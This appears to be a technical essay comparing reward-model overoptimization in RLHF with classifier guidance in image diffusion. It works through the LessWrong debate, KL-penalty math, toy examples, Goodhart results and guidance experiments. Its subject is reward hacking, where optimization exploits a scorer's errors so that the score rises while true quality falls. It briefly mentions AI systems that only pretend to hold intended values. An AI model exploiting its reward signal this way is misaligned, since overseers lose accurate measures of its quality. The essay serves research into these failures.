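# Reward-model overoptimization in language models compared with guided image generation

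## The argument about generated faces and what a test of it requires

Reward-model overoptimization is a failure in training language models. Developers train one network to score answers, then train the language model to earn high scores. Past some point, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Image generators can fail in a way that looks similar. A second network scores how well a picture fits a target, and the generator follows the score. If it follows too closely, the picture stops looking like anything real. Some writers on AI risk treat the two failures as one phenomenon and use it in a dispute over whether a machine that had learned human values slightly wrong would do enormous damage by pursuing them with great force. Much of that dispute concerns an October 2022 argument about computer-generated faces.

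### Generators, scorers and KL divergence

Most image and video generators are diffusion models, while most language models are autoregressive, writing text one piece at a time. *Diffusion is spectral autoregression* describes the split as autoregression for language and diffusion for everything else. Lecture slides from Brown Deep Learning describe a diffusion model as one neural network that predicts a clean image from a noisy version of it. In training, developers add random noise to real pictures, and the network learns to recover either the picture or the noise. The two tasks are equivalent because each answer determines the other. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise at each step. Early steps tend to settle the large shapes and later ones the detail. The result is roughly a random draw from the kind of pictures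 the network saw in training.

Users seldom want a random sample. To get a goldfish, for example, a user can add a *scorer*, here meaning any learned network that rates outputs for another process to optimize against. At each step, the program calculates which small change to the picture would raise the goldfish score and applies it while removing noise as usual. When the scorer is an image classifier, this technique is called classifier guidance. The *guidance weight* is a number that sets how strongly the scorer steers the image.

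The usual scorer for language models is a *reward model*. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and the reward model is trained on these comparisons to give any answer a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that scored well more likely. The language model before this stage is called the *reference model*, or prior. In guided image generation, the prior is the image generator without guidance.

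Developers usually keep the language model from drifting too far by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized model π has moved from the reference model π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over answers *y* written by π, of [log π(*y*) − log π₀(*y*)]

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the optimized model writes *y*, and π₀(*y*) is the probability that the reference model does. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. If a model wrote only the top thousandth of the reference model's answers, in the same relative proportions, its divergence would be ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. The penalty and the guidance weight have related roles, and a single formula covers both.

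### Boredom and noses

*Value is Fragile*, an essay that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published in January 2009, presents the older side of the dispute. It argues that a future not shaped by goals inherited, reliably and in detail, from human morality would contain almost nothing of worth. Yudkowsky supports this by imagining minds that have nearly all of human value but lack one part. A mind without boredom finds the single best experience and replays it forever. A mind that values the feelings of discovery and love, but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, can feel that it has made a great discovery when it hasn't. He also imagines real discoveries being made with nobody conscious to enjoy them. "A single blow and all value shatters", he writes, though he immediately adds that only some blows would do this. The essay states the conclusion of a long argument and leaves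 most of the premises to his earlier posts.

Katja Grace replies in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, dated 31 August 2022 and posted to the forum LessWrong on 14 October. She objects to the word "fragile". Yudkowsky's examples, she argues, show that value is lost when a whole component is set to zero. They tell us little about smaller errors, which are more likely when a system learns by imitating a great deal of data. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face, yet trained generators do not leave out noses. Grace displayed eight unselected faces from This Person Does Not Exist, a website of generated portraits. Almost none of the site's faces have obvious anatomical errors. She once saw one made of neon green goo, but guessed that developers who cared could make such cases very rare.

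She compares an adult who forgets boredom when writing down human values from memory to a child who forgets the nose when drawing a face from memory. She suspects that writing values down this way was closer to the plan for AI in 2009 than anything deep learning does.

Grace uses *d* for the distance between human values and the values an AI has after training on them. More data makes *d* smaller. Humans also seem to learn much of their morality from examples, so people's values may differ from one another by a similar amount. Grace says she cannot describe a set of values that is close enough to human values to result from such training but would still be disastrous. She excludes systems that understand their situation and only pretend to have the intended values, because their values could be any distance from human ones.

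### The most face-like image

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, was unimpressed by the portraits. He argued that one should ask for the most face-like image the network can find, and that this image does not look human. On this view, the portraits look fine because nobody has optimized them hard to be face-like.

The LessWrong commenters found two readings of "most face-like". The first is the most probable face according to the generator. One commenter pointed out that this is easy to produce by setting the generator's random inputs to zero, the centre of their range, and that the result is a normal face. The second is the image that a fixed face classifier rates highest, whatever it looks like. The same commenter doubted that this reading mattered, since nobody uses the models that way.

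Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, thought it was the only reading that mattered. Someone who wants a really good essay wants the one that scores highest on some measure of quality, not the most probable human essay, which Gao said would be a single word or, after correcting for length, one word repeated over and over. The measure therefore has to stay reliable when something searches for its maximum, which he argued is much harder to achieve than reliability on ordinary examples.

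Jacob Cannell, a LessWrong writer who expects advanced AI to resemble the brain, replied that Soares and Gao misunderstood image generators. A text-guided diffusion model combines a generator, which has learned what realistic images are like, with a scorer, which has learned which images fit which words. It *samples* from the realistic images that fit the words rather than searching for the image with the highest score. Cannell agreed that the scorer alone produces rubbish, like the output of DeepDream, a 2015 Google program that altered pictures to increase a classifier's activations and filled them with eyes and dogs. He said the generator alone produces dull natural textures. He thought an AI could plan in the same way, by combining a learned model of plausible futures with a learned judgement of which ones are good, and that Grace's comparison was therefore better than her critics allowed.

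Gao replied that his point had been that generators do not maximize "faciness", so good portraits are poor evidence about systems that are optimized for a high score. Turning to Cannell's own example, he wrote that when a scorer guides a diffusion model, there *is* optimization pressure on faciness, regularized by distance from the prior, and that this is like doing RLHF for essay quality with a KL penalty. He granted that the regularization keeps the images realistic and that removing it produces nightmarish ones. His concern was that staying near the prior trades quality for typicality. Faces lose little quality this way because they are common in the training data, but he expected worse faces from a generator that had not been trained on any.

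Cannell held that the ability to write typical essays and the ability to recognize good ones both matter. He also said that more optimization produces results that score better on the objective, and that it would make outcomes worse only in a fairly contrived scenario. Gao thought that most or all of the difficulty of alignment, getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, comes from strongly optimizing an objective that is not quite the intended one. He suggested that this difference might underlie all their other disagreements.

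The two agreed on more of the facts than their tone suggests. Both expected an unrestrained scorer to produce garbage, and both thought a scorer working with a good prior can produce fine pictures. They disagreed about which of these a powerful AI would resemble, and no experiment on faces can settle that. But experiments could test Gao's analogy between guidance and RLHF, and Cannell's view that extra optimization does harm only in contrived cases.

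### Two claims about learning

Grace's faces are good evidence that a network can learn a complicated concept well enough to generate typical examples of it. Soares and Gao were disputing a different claim, that a learned scorer stays accurate when something optimizes hard against it. One participant in the thread said that Grace had never claimed this about face classifiers, which seems a fair reading of her text, and doubted that safe AI requires such accuracy. But her argument about *d* is meant to reassure people about systems that act on their learned values, and for those systems the scorer's accuracy at the top of its range matters a good deal.

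The claims are not equivalent because they count errors differently. Let the scorer's rating of an output *x* be *s*(*x*) = *q*(*x*) + *e*(*x*), where *q* is the true quality and *e* the error. Training on more data reduces the average size of *e* over ordinary examples, which is a natural reading of Grace's *d*. But optimization selects outputs with a high *s*, so it favours a high *e* as well as a high *q*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scorer is right about every output except one in a million, and rates that one far above all the rest. A check of a thousand random outputs would almost certainly find no errors, even though the highest-rated of ten million would almost certainly be one the scorer got wrong.

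*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples (inputs found by searching for a network's mistakes), describes a case simple enough to check with geometry. A network has to distinguish points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 from points on one of radius 1.3. It is right on nearly all random points, but its boundary between the spheres is slightly off in some directions, so it assigns some points on one sphere to the other. A person looking at the data would soon notice that every point is at one of two distances from the center. The network has not learned this rule, and its accuracy on random points does not reveal the failure.

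This shows that a scorer that looks excellent can still have such errors, but not that a search tied to a prior will find them. In both guided image generation and RLHF, the search is normally tied to a prior.

### Four signs of an exploited scorer

A rising score and falling quality can have duller causes than a search that finds a scorer's mistakes. The people who compared answers may have had a weakness for long ones, in which case the reward model learned their taste correctly and the fault lies in the labels. In an image generator, a large guidance weight might spoil the picture through the arithmetic of sampling, whatever the scorer is like. It takes several observations together to tell these cases apart. An output fits the *adversarial pattern*, meaning that it exploits errors of its scorer instead of having the quality scored, to the extent that it shows four signs:

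1. The optimized score rises while the rating of a held-out judge falls. A held-out judge is a person or model that rates the outputs and that nobody optimized against.
2. The outputs leave the range of natural examples, as a DeepDream picture leaves the range of photographs.
3. The gain does not carry over to scorers that developers trained independently for the same task.
4. Making the scorer more robust reduces the damage. One way to do this is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that the network gets wrong and train it on them with the correct labels.

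In experiments on language models, the score that training pushes up is called the *proxy reward*. The *gold reward* comes from a judge treated as the truth, usually a larger reward model that also supplied the proxy's training labels. *Overoptimization* is optimization past the point where the gold reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Normally distributed errors unrelated to quality would not explain that fall, because picking high scores would still pick better outputs on average, though less good than their scores suggest. Almost anyone can judge a generated face, but long answers can mislead human readers as well, and a gold reward model has errors of its own. The same pattern is therefore weaker evidence for text than for faces.

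None of the signs is conclusive alone. In the sphere example, the misjudged points lie exactly on the natural data, so an output can exploit an error without looking strange. Comparing independently trained scorers is probably the best single check, because a quirk of one network should mostly be absent from another, while a bias in the labels will appear in every network that learned from them. However, networks with the same design and the same data may share quirks too.

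The analogy would gain support if both systems showed all four signs while a prior still restrained the search. A language model's answers would drift into unnatural language as the KL divergence grew, score highly on one reward model but no others, and improve when developers hardened that reward model. It would count against the analogy if overoptimized answers stayed fluent and ordinary, other reward models scored them just as highly, and only new human judgements fixed the problem. Language models would then be correctly learning a flawed description of what people want, and we could learn little about them from grotesque generated faces. The analogy could also fail on the image side if guided images deteriorated in the same way without a separate scorer to exploit.

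## How a scorer reshapes a model's outputs

Gao's comparison between a guided image generator and a language model trained with a KL penalty is algebraically correct. Both methods target the same kind of distribution, in which each output's prior probability is multiplied by an exponential function of its score.

### The shared formula

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the reference model produces an output *x*, which can be a text or an image, and let *r*(*x*) be its score. RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the distribution π that maximizes

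J(π) = average of *r*(*x*) under π − β · KL(π ‖ *p*)

The number β is the price of divergence. Without the penalty, the best π would produce nothing except the highest-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this collapse would happen even if the reward were perfect, because the unpenalized objective gives no credit for variety. With the penalty, they show, the optimum is

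π\*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of *p*(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β) over all outputs and makes the probabilities add up to one.

The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets it out with β kept explicit. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives *r*(*x*) = β · [log π\*(*x*) − log *p*(*x*) + log Z]. Substituting this for the reward in J makes the log *p*(*x*) terms cancel against those in the penalty, which leaves

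J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only maximum.

Korbak and his co-authors interpret the result as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, the optimum is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

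Classifier guidance has the same form. The classifier estimates *p*(*c*|*x*), the probability that image *x* belongs to class *c*, and the sampler targets a distribution proportional to *p*(*x*) · *p*(*c*|*x*)^*w*, where *w* is the guidance weight. If *r*(*x*) = log *p*(*c*|*x*), then exp(*r*(*x*)/β) is *p*(*c*|*x*)^(1/β), so *w* = 1/β. At weight 1, guidance raises the probability of an image the classifier rates at 90% by a factor of 1.8 relative to one it rates at 50%. At weight 10, where β is 0.1, the factor is about 357.

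Published guidance weights can't always be compared directly, because some generators already take the class as an input. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, note that weight *w* on such a generator should in theory have the same effect as weight *w* + 1 on a generator that ignores the class.

Under this formula, some scoring errors are harmless and others are harmful. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the output probabilities unchanged because the constant cancels in Z. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this case to show that an inaccurate proxy need not reduce true reward. Doubling every score, however, has the same effect as halving β, even though the ranking of the outputs stays the same.

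### Three outputs

A toy example shows how a small scoring error can come to dominate a model's outputs. Suppose the model can produce three outputs: a dull one, a good one, and a rare bad one that the scorer overrates.

| Output | Prior probability | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.0999 | 1 | 1 |
| Rare and bad | 0.0001 | 3 | −5 |

Let the strength *w* be 1/β, as above. At strength 3, each prior probability gets multiplied by exp(3 · reward):

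- dull: 0.9 · e⁰ = 0.900
- good: 0.0999 · e³ ≈ 2.007
- rare and bad: 0.0001 · e⁹ ≈ 0.810

The total, Z, is about 3.717. Dividing by it gives probabilities of 0.242, 0.540 and 0.218. The expected true value is therefore 0.540 − 5 · 0.218 ≈ −0.55. The expected proxy reward is 0.540 + 3 · 0.218 ≈ 1.19, and the KL divergence is 3 · 1.19 − ln 3.717, or about 2.27 nats. The same steps give the other rows:

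| Strength | Probability of the rare output | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.218 | 1.19 | −0.55 | 2.27 |
| 4 | 0.719 | 2.40 | −3.35 | 6.48 |

The proxy reward keeps rising as strength increases. The true value more than triples, peaks just below strength 2, and then collapses. Up to the peak, most of the change is good outputs replacing dull ones, which is what the developer wanted.

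The turn depends on the rare output's score and prior probability. The rare output's harm cancels the good output's benefit when 5 · 0.0001 · e^(3*w*) equals 0.0999 · e^*w*, at a strength of about 2.65. If the rare output's score were 5 instead of 3, they would cancel at 1.3. If its prior probability were ten thousand times smaller, they would cancel at about 7.3. If its score were 1, the same as the good output's, there would be no turn, because the two outputs would keep their original ratio of 999 to 1. The true value would then rise towards 0.994.

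*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that optimization increases the average of any property exactly when that property correlates positively with the exponential weight among the reference model's outputs. In the toy example, true value correlates positively with the weight at low strength, when the good output accounts for most of the correlation. The correlation is negative at strengths 3 and 4 because the exponential makes the rare output's weight so large.

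Errors at the top of the scorer's range therefore matter far more than errors at the bottom. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares a scorer that reverses the order of the best few percent of outputs with one that reverses the order of the worst few percent. With errors at the top, performance can look acceptable at a small KL divergence, but the win rate collapses as the divergence grows. Ranking the good outputs correctly is enough for a reward model to guide training well.

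*Optimizing the Score* cites work by Khalaf and colleagues on methods that select among finished answers. With these methods, true reward can rise and then fall, improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

### How each method searches

Korbak and his co-authors distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach the target. The formula describes only the target. Guidance, best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning differ in how they reach or miss it.

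*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) introduced a version of classifier guidance for generators that draw each slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. Guidance shifts the mean to μ + *w* · Σ · gradient, where *w* sets the guidance strength and the gradient points in the direction in which log *p*(*c*|*x*), the classifier's log-probability of class *c* given image *x*, rises fastest. Developers train the classifier on noisy images because it has to score half-finished ones. The shift relies on a linear approximation of the log-probability near μ, which is reasonable when the steps are small.

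By Bayes' rule, guiding a generator with an accurate classifier at a weight of 1 should produce ordinary pictures of the chosen class. When Dhariwal and Nichol used a weight of 1 with a generator that had no class input, the classifier gave the finished pictures about a 50% probability of belonging to the right class, but the pictures did not look like that class. Raising the weight brought the probability close to 100% and produced recognizable pictures.

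Even with small steps, guidance does not sample the target distribution exactly. To do that, the program would need to reweight the distribution before adding noise. Guidance reweights distributions that already contain noise, which gives a different result. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *What does guidance do?* with two classes that do not overlap and a classifier that is right everywhere. The classifier gives every image in the chosen class a probability of 1 and every other image 0, so raising these probabilities to a power changes nothing, and the target is the same at every positive weight. Yet as the weight grows, the guided samples crowd towards the edge of the class farthest from the other one. This happens even when the generator's predictions are exact. They also show with a constructed example that, with any error in those predictions, a large enough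 weight can push samples outside the data.

Other papers report the same mismatch. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the condition under which guidance would hit its target and concludes that this condition generally fails. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) finds a mismatch at every positive guidance weight in generators of discrete symbols. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study the variant that steers with the generator's own predictions instead of a separate classifier. They solve a simplified model exactly and find that guidance exaggerates distinctive features and draws samples towards a single picture, the one the generator would make from zero noise. They also observe both effects in large image generators. The mismatch can be avoided in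 at least one family of cases, binary data with a score that is a weighted sum of the bits. McDonald and Bartlett (2026) give an exact rule for these cases in *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*. Their method changes the generator's input rather than its output.

Best-of-*n* draws *n* outputs from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. It can return an output *x* only if *x* is among the *n* draws, and the chance of that is at most *n* · *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the reference model's probability of producing *x* in one draw. So best-of-*n* makes no output more than *n* times as likely as it was under the reference model. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL divergence from the reference model is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 5.9 nats for a thousand draws.

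The cap makes a large difference in the toy example. Best-of-50 returns the rare, bad output about 0.5% of the time and the good one about 99% of the time, for an expected true value of 0.96. Its KL divergence is 2.26 nats, almost the same as that of the exponential formula at strength 3, where the true value was −0.55. The formula earns more proxy reward, 1.19 against 1.00, but the extra comes from the bad output. KL divergence alone therefore does not determine how much harm an imperfect scorer does, even with the prior and the scores held fixed. Best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores, so an output with an enormous score is chosen no more often than one whose score is barely the highest. Past about 1,800 draws, though, the bad output turns up often enough to make the expected true value negative.

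Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm, limits how far each update can move the model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as a practical way to solve the KL-penalized problem approximately. PPO needs only the scores, not the scorer's gradient, which suits text because words can't be changed by small amounts. Guidance uses the scorer's gradient with respect to the image, and Ho and Salimans note that this resembles an adversarial attack on the classifier. A policy-gradient method such as PPO can exploit a scoring error only after the model has written an answer that triggers it.

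Reinforcement learning, however, has no *n*-fold cap. Suppose an answer initially appears about once in ten thousand samples. If it scores well, the next version of the model writes it more often, and these gains compound. After thirteen doublings, the answer is more than eight thousand times as likely.

The path training takes also affects a model's outputs. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall if the model drifts towards a bad answer with a middling proxy reward and stays there, even though that reward is too low for the answer to be the final optimum. Developers also usually stop training well before the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the Bayesian reading describes where training converges, and that in practice an explicit KL penalty adds little compared with stopping at a chosen divergence. At the same divergence, the penalty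 gives a higher proxy reward but no higher true reward.

### When the penalty fails

The toy example has three possible scores, but with a very large range of scores, the formula may have no solution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and study what happens when extreme values are not rare enough. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every positive *a*, the chance of exceeding *t* eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−*at*). The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

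If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value is light-tailed, these policies are barely better than the reference model by that measure. They can be constructed by moving a little probability onto outputs with very high scores. Suppose the chance of a score above *t* is e^(−√*t*). For *t* = 10,000, that chance is e^(−100). Raising it to one in a thousand increases the average score by about 10 and adds about 0.09 nats of KL divergence. With a larger *t*, the same gain requires even less divergence, roughly 10/√*t* nats. With an exponential tail, e^(−*t*), any policy that gains 10 must diverge by at least 7.6 nats. In the formula, a heavy-tailed reward makes Z infinite for every β, so no KL penalty is large enough to prevent this problem.

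The result for light tails is reassuring but needs more conditions. If V and X are independent and both light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution, then the true value of the optimal policy grows without bound as β approaches zero. The result depends heavily on independence. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the error averages zero at every level of true value and always has light tails, but is large only for outputs of ordinary quality. Extreme totals then come almost entirely from ordinary outputs with large errors in their favour, and stronger selection stops improving the true value.

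The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad policies exist, but training might not find them. An output with a prior probability of e^(−100) will not turn up by chance. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly did not find them. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and so did one reward model's scores for 30,000 random token strings. The other model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring strings found some, but they were so improbable that using the best of them 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

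Light-tailed, independent errors would not make true reward fall under optimization, yet Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI had already measured such a fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true value are not independent, because the features that earn undeserved reward may also make an answer worse. They add that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

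Later work has examined both conditions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reached a parallel result about the tail of the gap between goal and measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that goal and error are independent. If the two are jointly normal, even if they are correlated, selecting for a high proxy still raises the goal as long as the goal varies more than the error. In one case where the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small, the same selection drives the goal to its minimum. The normal case cannot explain a goal that rises and then falls, because the average goal is then a straight-line function of the proxy. For the goal to start falling, its relation to the error must change near the top of the range, as it does in the toy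 example.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the most direct answer to Kwa and colleagues. They replace the KL penalty with one based on the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as a limiting case. Higher orders give more weight to outputs whose probability has risen by a large factor. In the example with √*t*, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.09 nats has a second-order Rényi divergence of about 86 nats. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting this divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward, for heavy tails of the form e^(−*t*^θ) with θ below 1. In their experiments, with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token strings planted to attack the scorer, higher orders reduced the inflation and kept proxy and gold reward closer together than KL did. At infinite order,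 the Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any output's probability has risen. Best-of-*n* keeps this logarithm at or below log *n* without any penalty.

In classifier guidance, the score is a log-probability, so it cannot exceed zero, whereas a reward model's score usually has no upper limit. If a classifier gives a probability of 1 to one in every thousand of the generator's ordinary images, Z is at least 0.001, and no image is more than a thousand times as likely under the target distribution as under the generator, whatever the weight.

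### The same target, different errors

The formula supports part of Gao's analogy, but it does not show that guidance and KL-penalized training fail in the same way. If the rare output in the toy example had a true value of 2 instead of −5, every proxy reward and KL divergence in the table would stay the same, but the expected true value would keep rising with strength, reaching 1.68 at strength 4. The two cases have the same prior, scores and strengths, and differ only in whether the scorer's highest ratings are mistakes.

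An image classifier and a reward model learn from different data and could easily make different mistakes. Guidance can miss its target even with a perfect classifier, as in the case of the two separate classes.

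## How guided image generation goes wrong

Real image classifiers make mistakes, and guidance follows their gradients, which can be wrong even where their labels are right.

### One step of classifier guidance

To make a goldfish with the method in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, a program starts from pure noise and repeats four operations, typically 250 times:

1. The generator takes the current noisy image and predicts the mean μ and covariance Σ of a slightly cleaner one.
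2. The classifier takes the same noisy image and returns a probability for "goldfish". The program computes the gradient of the logarithm of that probability, which gives, for each pixel value, how fast the log-probability would rise if the value increased.
3. The program multiplies the gradient by Σ and by the guidance weight and adds the result to μ.
4. The program draws the next image at random from a Gaussian with the shifted mean and the original covariance.

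In an invented example, the generator predicts a mean of 0.50 and a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1) for one pixel value, and the classifier's gradient is 3. A guidance weight of 1 moves the mean by 0.03, well within the random variation of the step. A weight of 10 moves it by 0.30 to 0.80, three standard deviations above the generator's prediction. Without guidance, a value at least that high would turn up about once in 740 draws. The generator's next prediction starts from the altered image and may undo part of the shift, but then the classifier's gradient pushes again.

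The derivation of this procedure requires a classifier that estimates, from a noisy image alone, the probability that the finished picture belongs to the class. Early in sampling, even an ideal classifier would give an uncertain prediction. A classifier trained on clean photographs doesn't estimate this probability, and its output on heavy noise can be close to arbitrary.

*GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) compared two classifiers of the same design, one trained on clean pictures and one on noisy ones, using synthetic pictures of four kinds of sports ball. Both were about 99% accurate on clean pictures. On noisy pictures, the clean-trained classifier was right 27% of the time, barely better than chance, and the noise-trained one was right 64% of the time. The clean-trained classifier's gradients at successive steps were nearly at right angles to one another, as random directions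 in a high-dimensional space would be. When it guided the generator, it classified only 16% of the results as the requested ball, compared with 97% for the noise-trained classifier.

The classifier trained on clean images still contained useful information. When Vaeth and colleagues gave it the generator's running estimate of the finished picture instead of the noisy image, and smoothed its gradients over time, its success rate rose to 86%. Each figure comes from only 64 pictures, but the differences are large.

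### What a larger weight does

Dhariwal and Nichol judged their pictures with four main measures:

- **Inception Score** uses an image classifier called Inception. The score is high when the classifier assigns each picture confidently to one class and the whole set covers many classes. It gives no credit for variety within a class.
- **FID** (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares Inception's internal activations on generated pictures with those on real ones. The calculation fits a Gaussian to each set of activations and measures the distance between the two, so lower is better. Both odd pictures and missing variety make it worse.
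- **Precision** measures fidelity. It is the share of generated pictures that fall within the region occupied by real ones in a network's feature space.
- **Recall** measures diversity. It is the share of real pictures that fall within the region occupied by generated ones.

The results below are for 256×256 pictures from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with a thousand classes.

| Generator | Guidance weight | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
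|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the class | none | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Ignores the class | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Ignores the class | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Takes the class as input | none | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Takes the class as input | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Takes the class as input | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

In the last three rows, the Inception Score keeps rising while FID improves and then worsens, a pattern that resembles overoptimization. However, precision also keeps rising, and recall falls by half. By these measures, the pictures at weight 10 are individually more realistic than those at weight 1, and FID is worse because the pictures have become too similar. Dhariwal and Nichol wrote that they could increase the weight tenfold without getting adversarial examples.

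One result fits this account less well. A variant of FID that is more sensitive to spatial layout got worse for both generators at a guidance weight of 10. For the generator that ignores the class, it rose from 6.35 without guidance to 10.40, even though ordinary FID fell by more than half. Lost variety could also explain this, so it is only weak evidence that the individual pictures got worse.

FID and Inception Score both rely on networks trained to recognize images. Ho and Salimans worried that classifier guidance might improve these scores simply because it fools classifiers. The method follows a classifier's gradient, which is also the standard way to build an adversarial example, and an image that fools one classifier may also fool the one used to compute the scores.

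"Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance" introduced a method that avoids classifier gradients by steering with the difference between the generator's predictions with and without the class. On 128×128 ImageNet pictures, a guidance weight of 0.3 improved FID from 7.27 to 2.43, but a weight of 4 worsened it to 21.53. The Inception Score rose throughout, from 82 to 421.

So Inception Score can rise while FID worsens without an attack on a classifier, and seeing this pattern in classifier guidance is weak evidence of one. But the result doesn't rule out an attack in classifier guidance, because two methods can produce the same curve for different reasons, and Ho and Salimans removed the suspected cause from only one of them.

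### A second classifier

A more direct check is to run the finished pictures through a classifier that did not guide them. Dinh, Liu and Xu (2024) did this for Dhariwal and Nichol's method in *Compress Guidance in Conditional Diffusion Sampling*. The guiding classifier assigned 90.8% of the pictures to the requested class. A second classifier with the same design and performance but different weights assigned 62.5% to that class, and ResNet-152, a standard classifier for clean photographs, assigned 34.2%.

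The twin scored far above the 0.1% expected by chance, so another network could recognize much of what guidance added. But 28 percentage points of the apparent success depended on one network's particular weights. This is good evidence that guidance exploits its scorer, because the two classifiers were equally good at the task. The ResNet-152 figure is harder to interpret because that network also differs in design and training.

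Dinh and colleagues also tracked both classifiers during sampling. The guiding classifier's loss settled by about step 120, while the twin's was still high. Some goldfish pictures had plenty of orange but few of the fish's other features. Picture quality improved when the researchers applied guidance at only 35 steps instead of all of them. The guiding classifier's apparent early success was therefore a poor reason to keep applying guidance, though these accuracies don't show whether the twin's rating would fall as the guidance weight rose.

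### The GLIDE experiment

A classifier that predicts class labels can't guide an image toward a typed caption. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) replaced the classifier with CLIP, an OpenAI network that converts a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers. CLIP is trained to make the dot product of the lists large when the picture and caption belong together. CLIP guidance follows the gradient of this dot product with respect to the picture. The researchers trained a version of CLIP on noisy images for this purpose.

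The researchers compared CLIP guidance with classifier-free guidance on the same 3.5-billion-parameter generator, which already took the caption as an input. As the guidance weights rose, CLIP guidance increased the *CLIP score*, CLIP's average rating of how well pictures match their captions, much more than classifier-free guidance did. But classifier-free guidance gave a better trade-off between FID and Inception Score, and mostly between precision and recall. They suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples for the CLIP model used in the evaluation, without matching the captions any better than classifier-free guidance did.

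The researchers showed people pairs of pictures and asked either which looked more photorealistic or which fitted the caption better. A tie counted as half a win for each picture. They first used ratings of this kind to find the best weight for each method, 2.0 for CLIP guidance and 3.0 for classifier-free guidance. They then compared the methods at those weights, with 1,000 comparisons for each question, and converted the results to Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. A lead of *D* points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

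| Method | Match to caption | Photorealism |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| No guidance | −106.2 | −88.6 |

These scores imply that people would prefer classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance about 71% of the time for photorealism and 62% of the time for caption match. The CLIP score is supposed to measure caption match, but it was higher for CLIP guidance, the opposite of the human ranking.

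At its best weight, CLIP guidance still made pictures fit their captions better than no guidance did, and it barely changed their photorealism. Compared with no guidance, it would win about 69% of the time on caption fit and 52% on photorealism.

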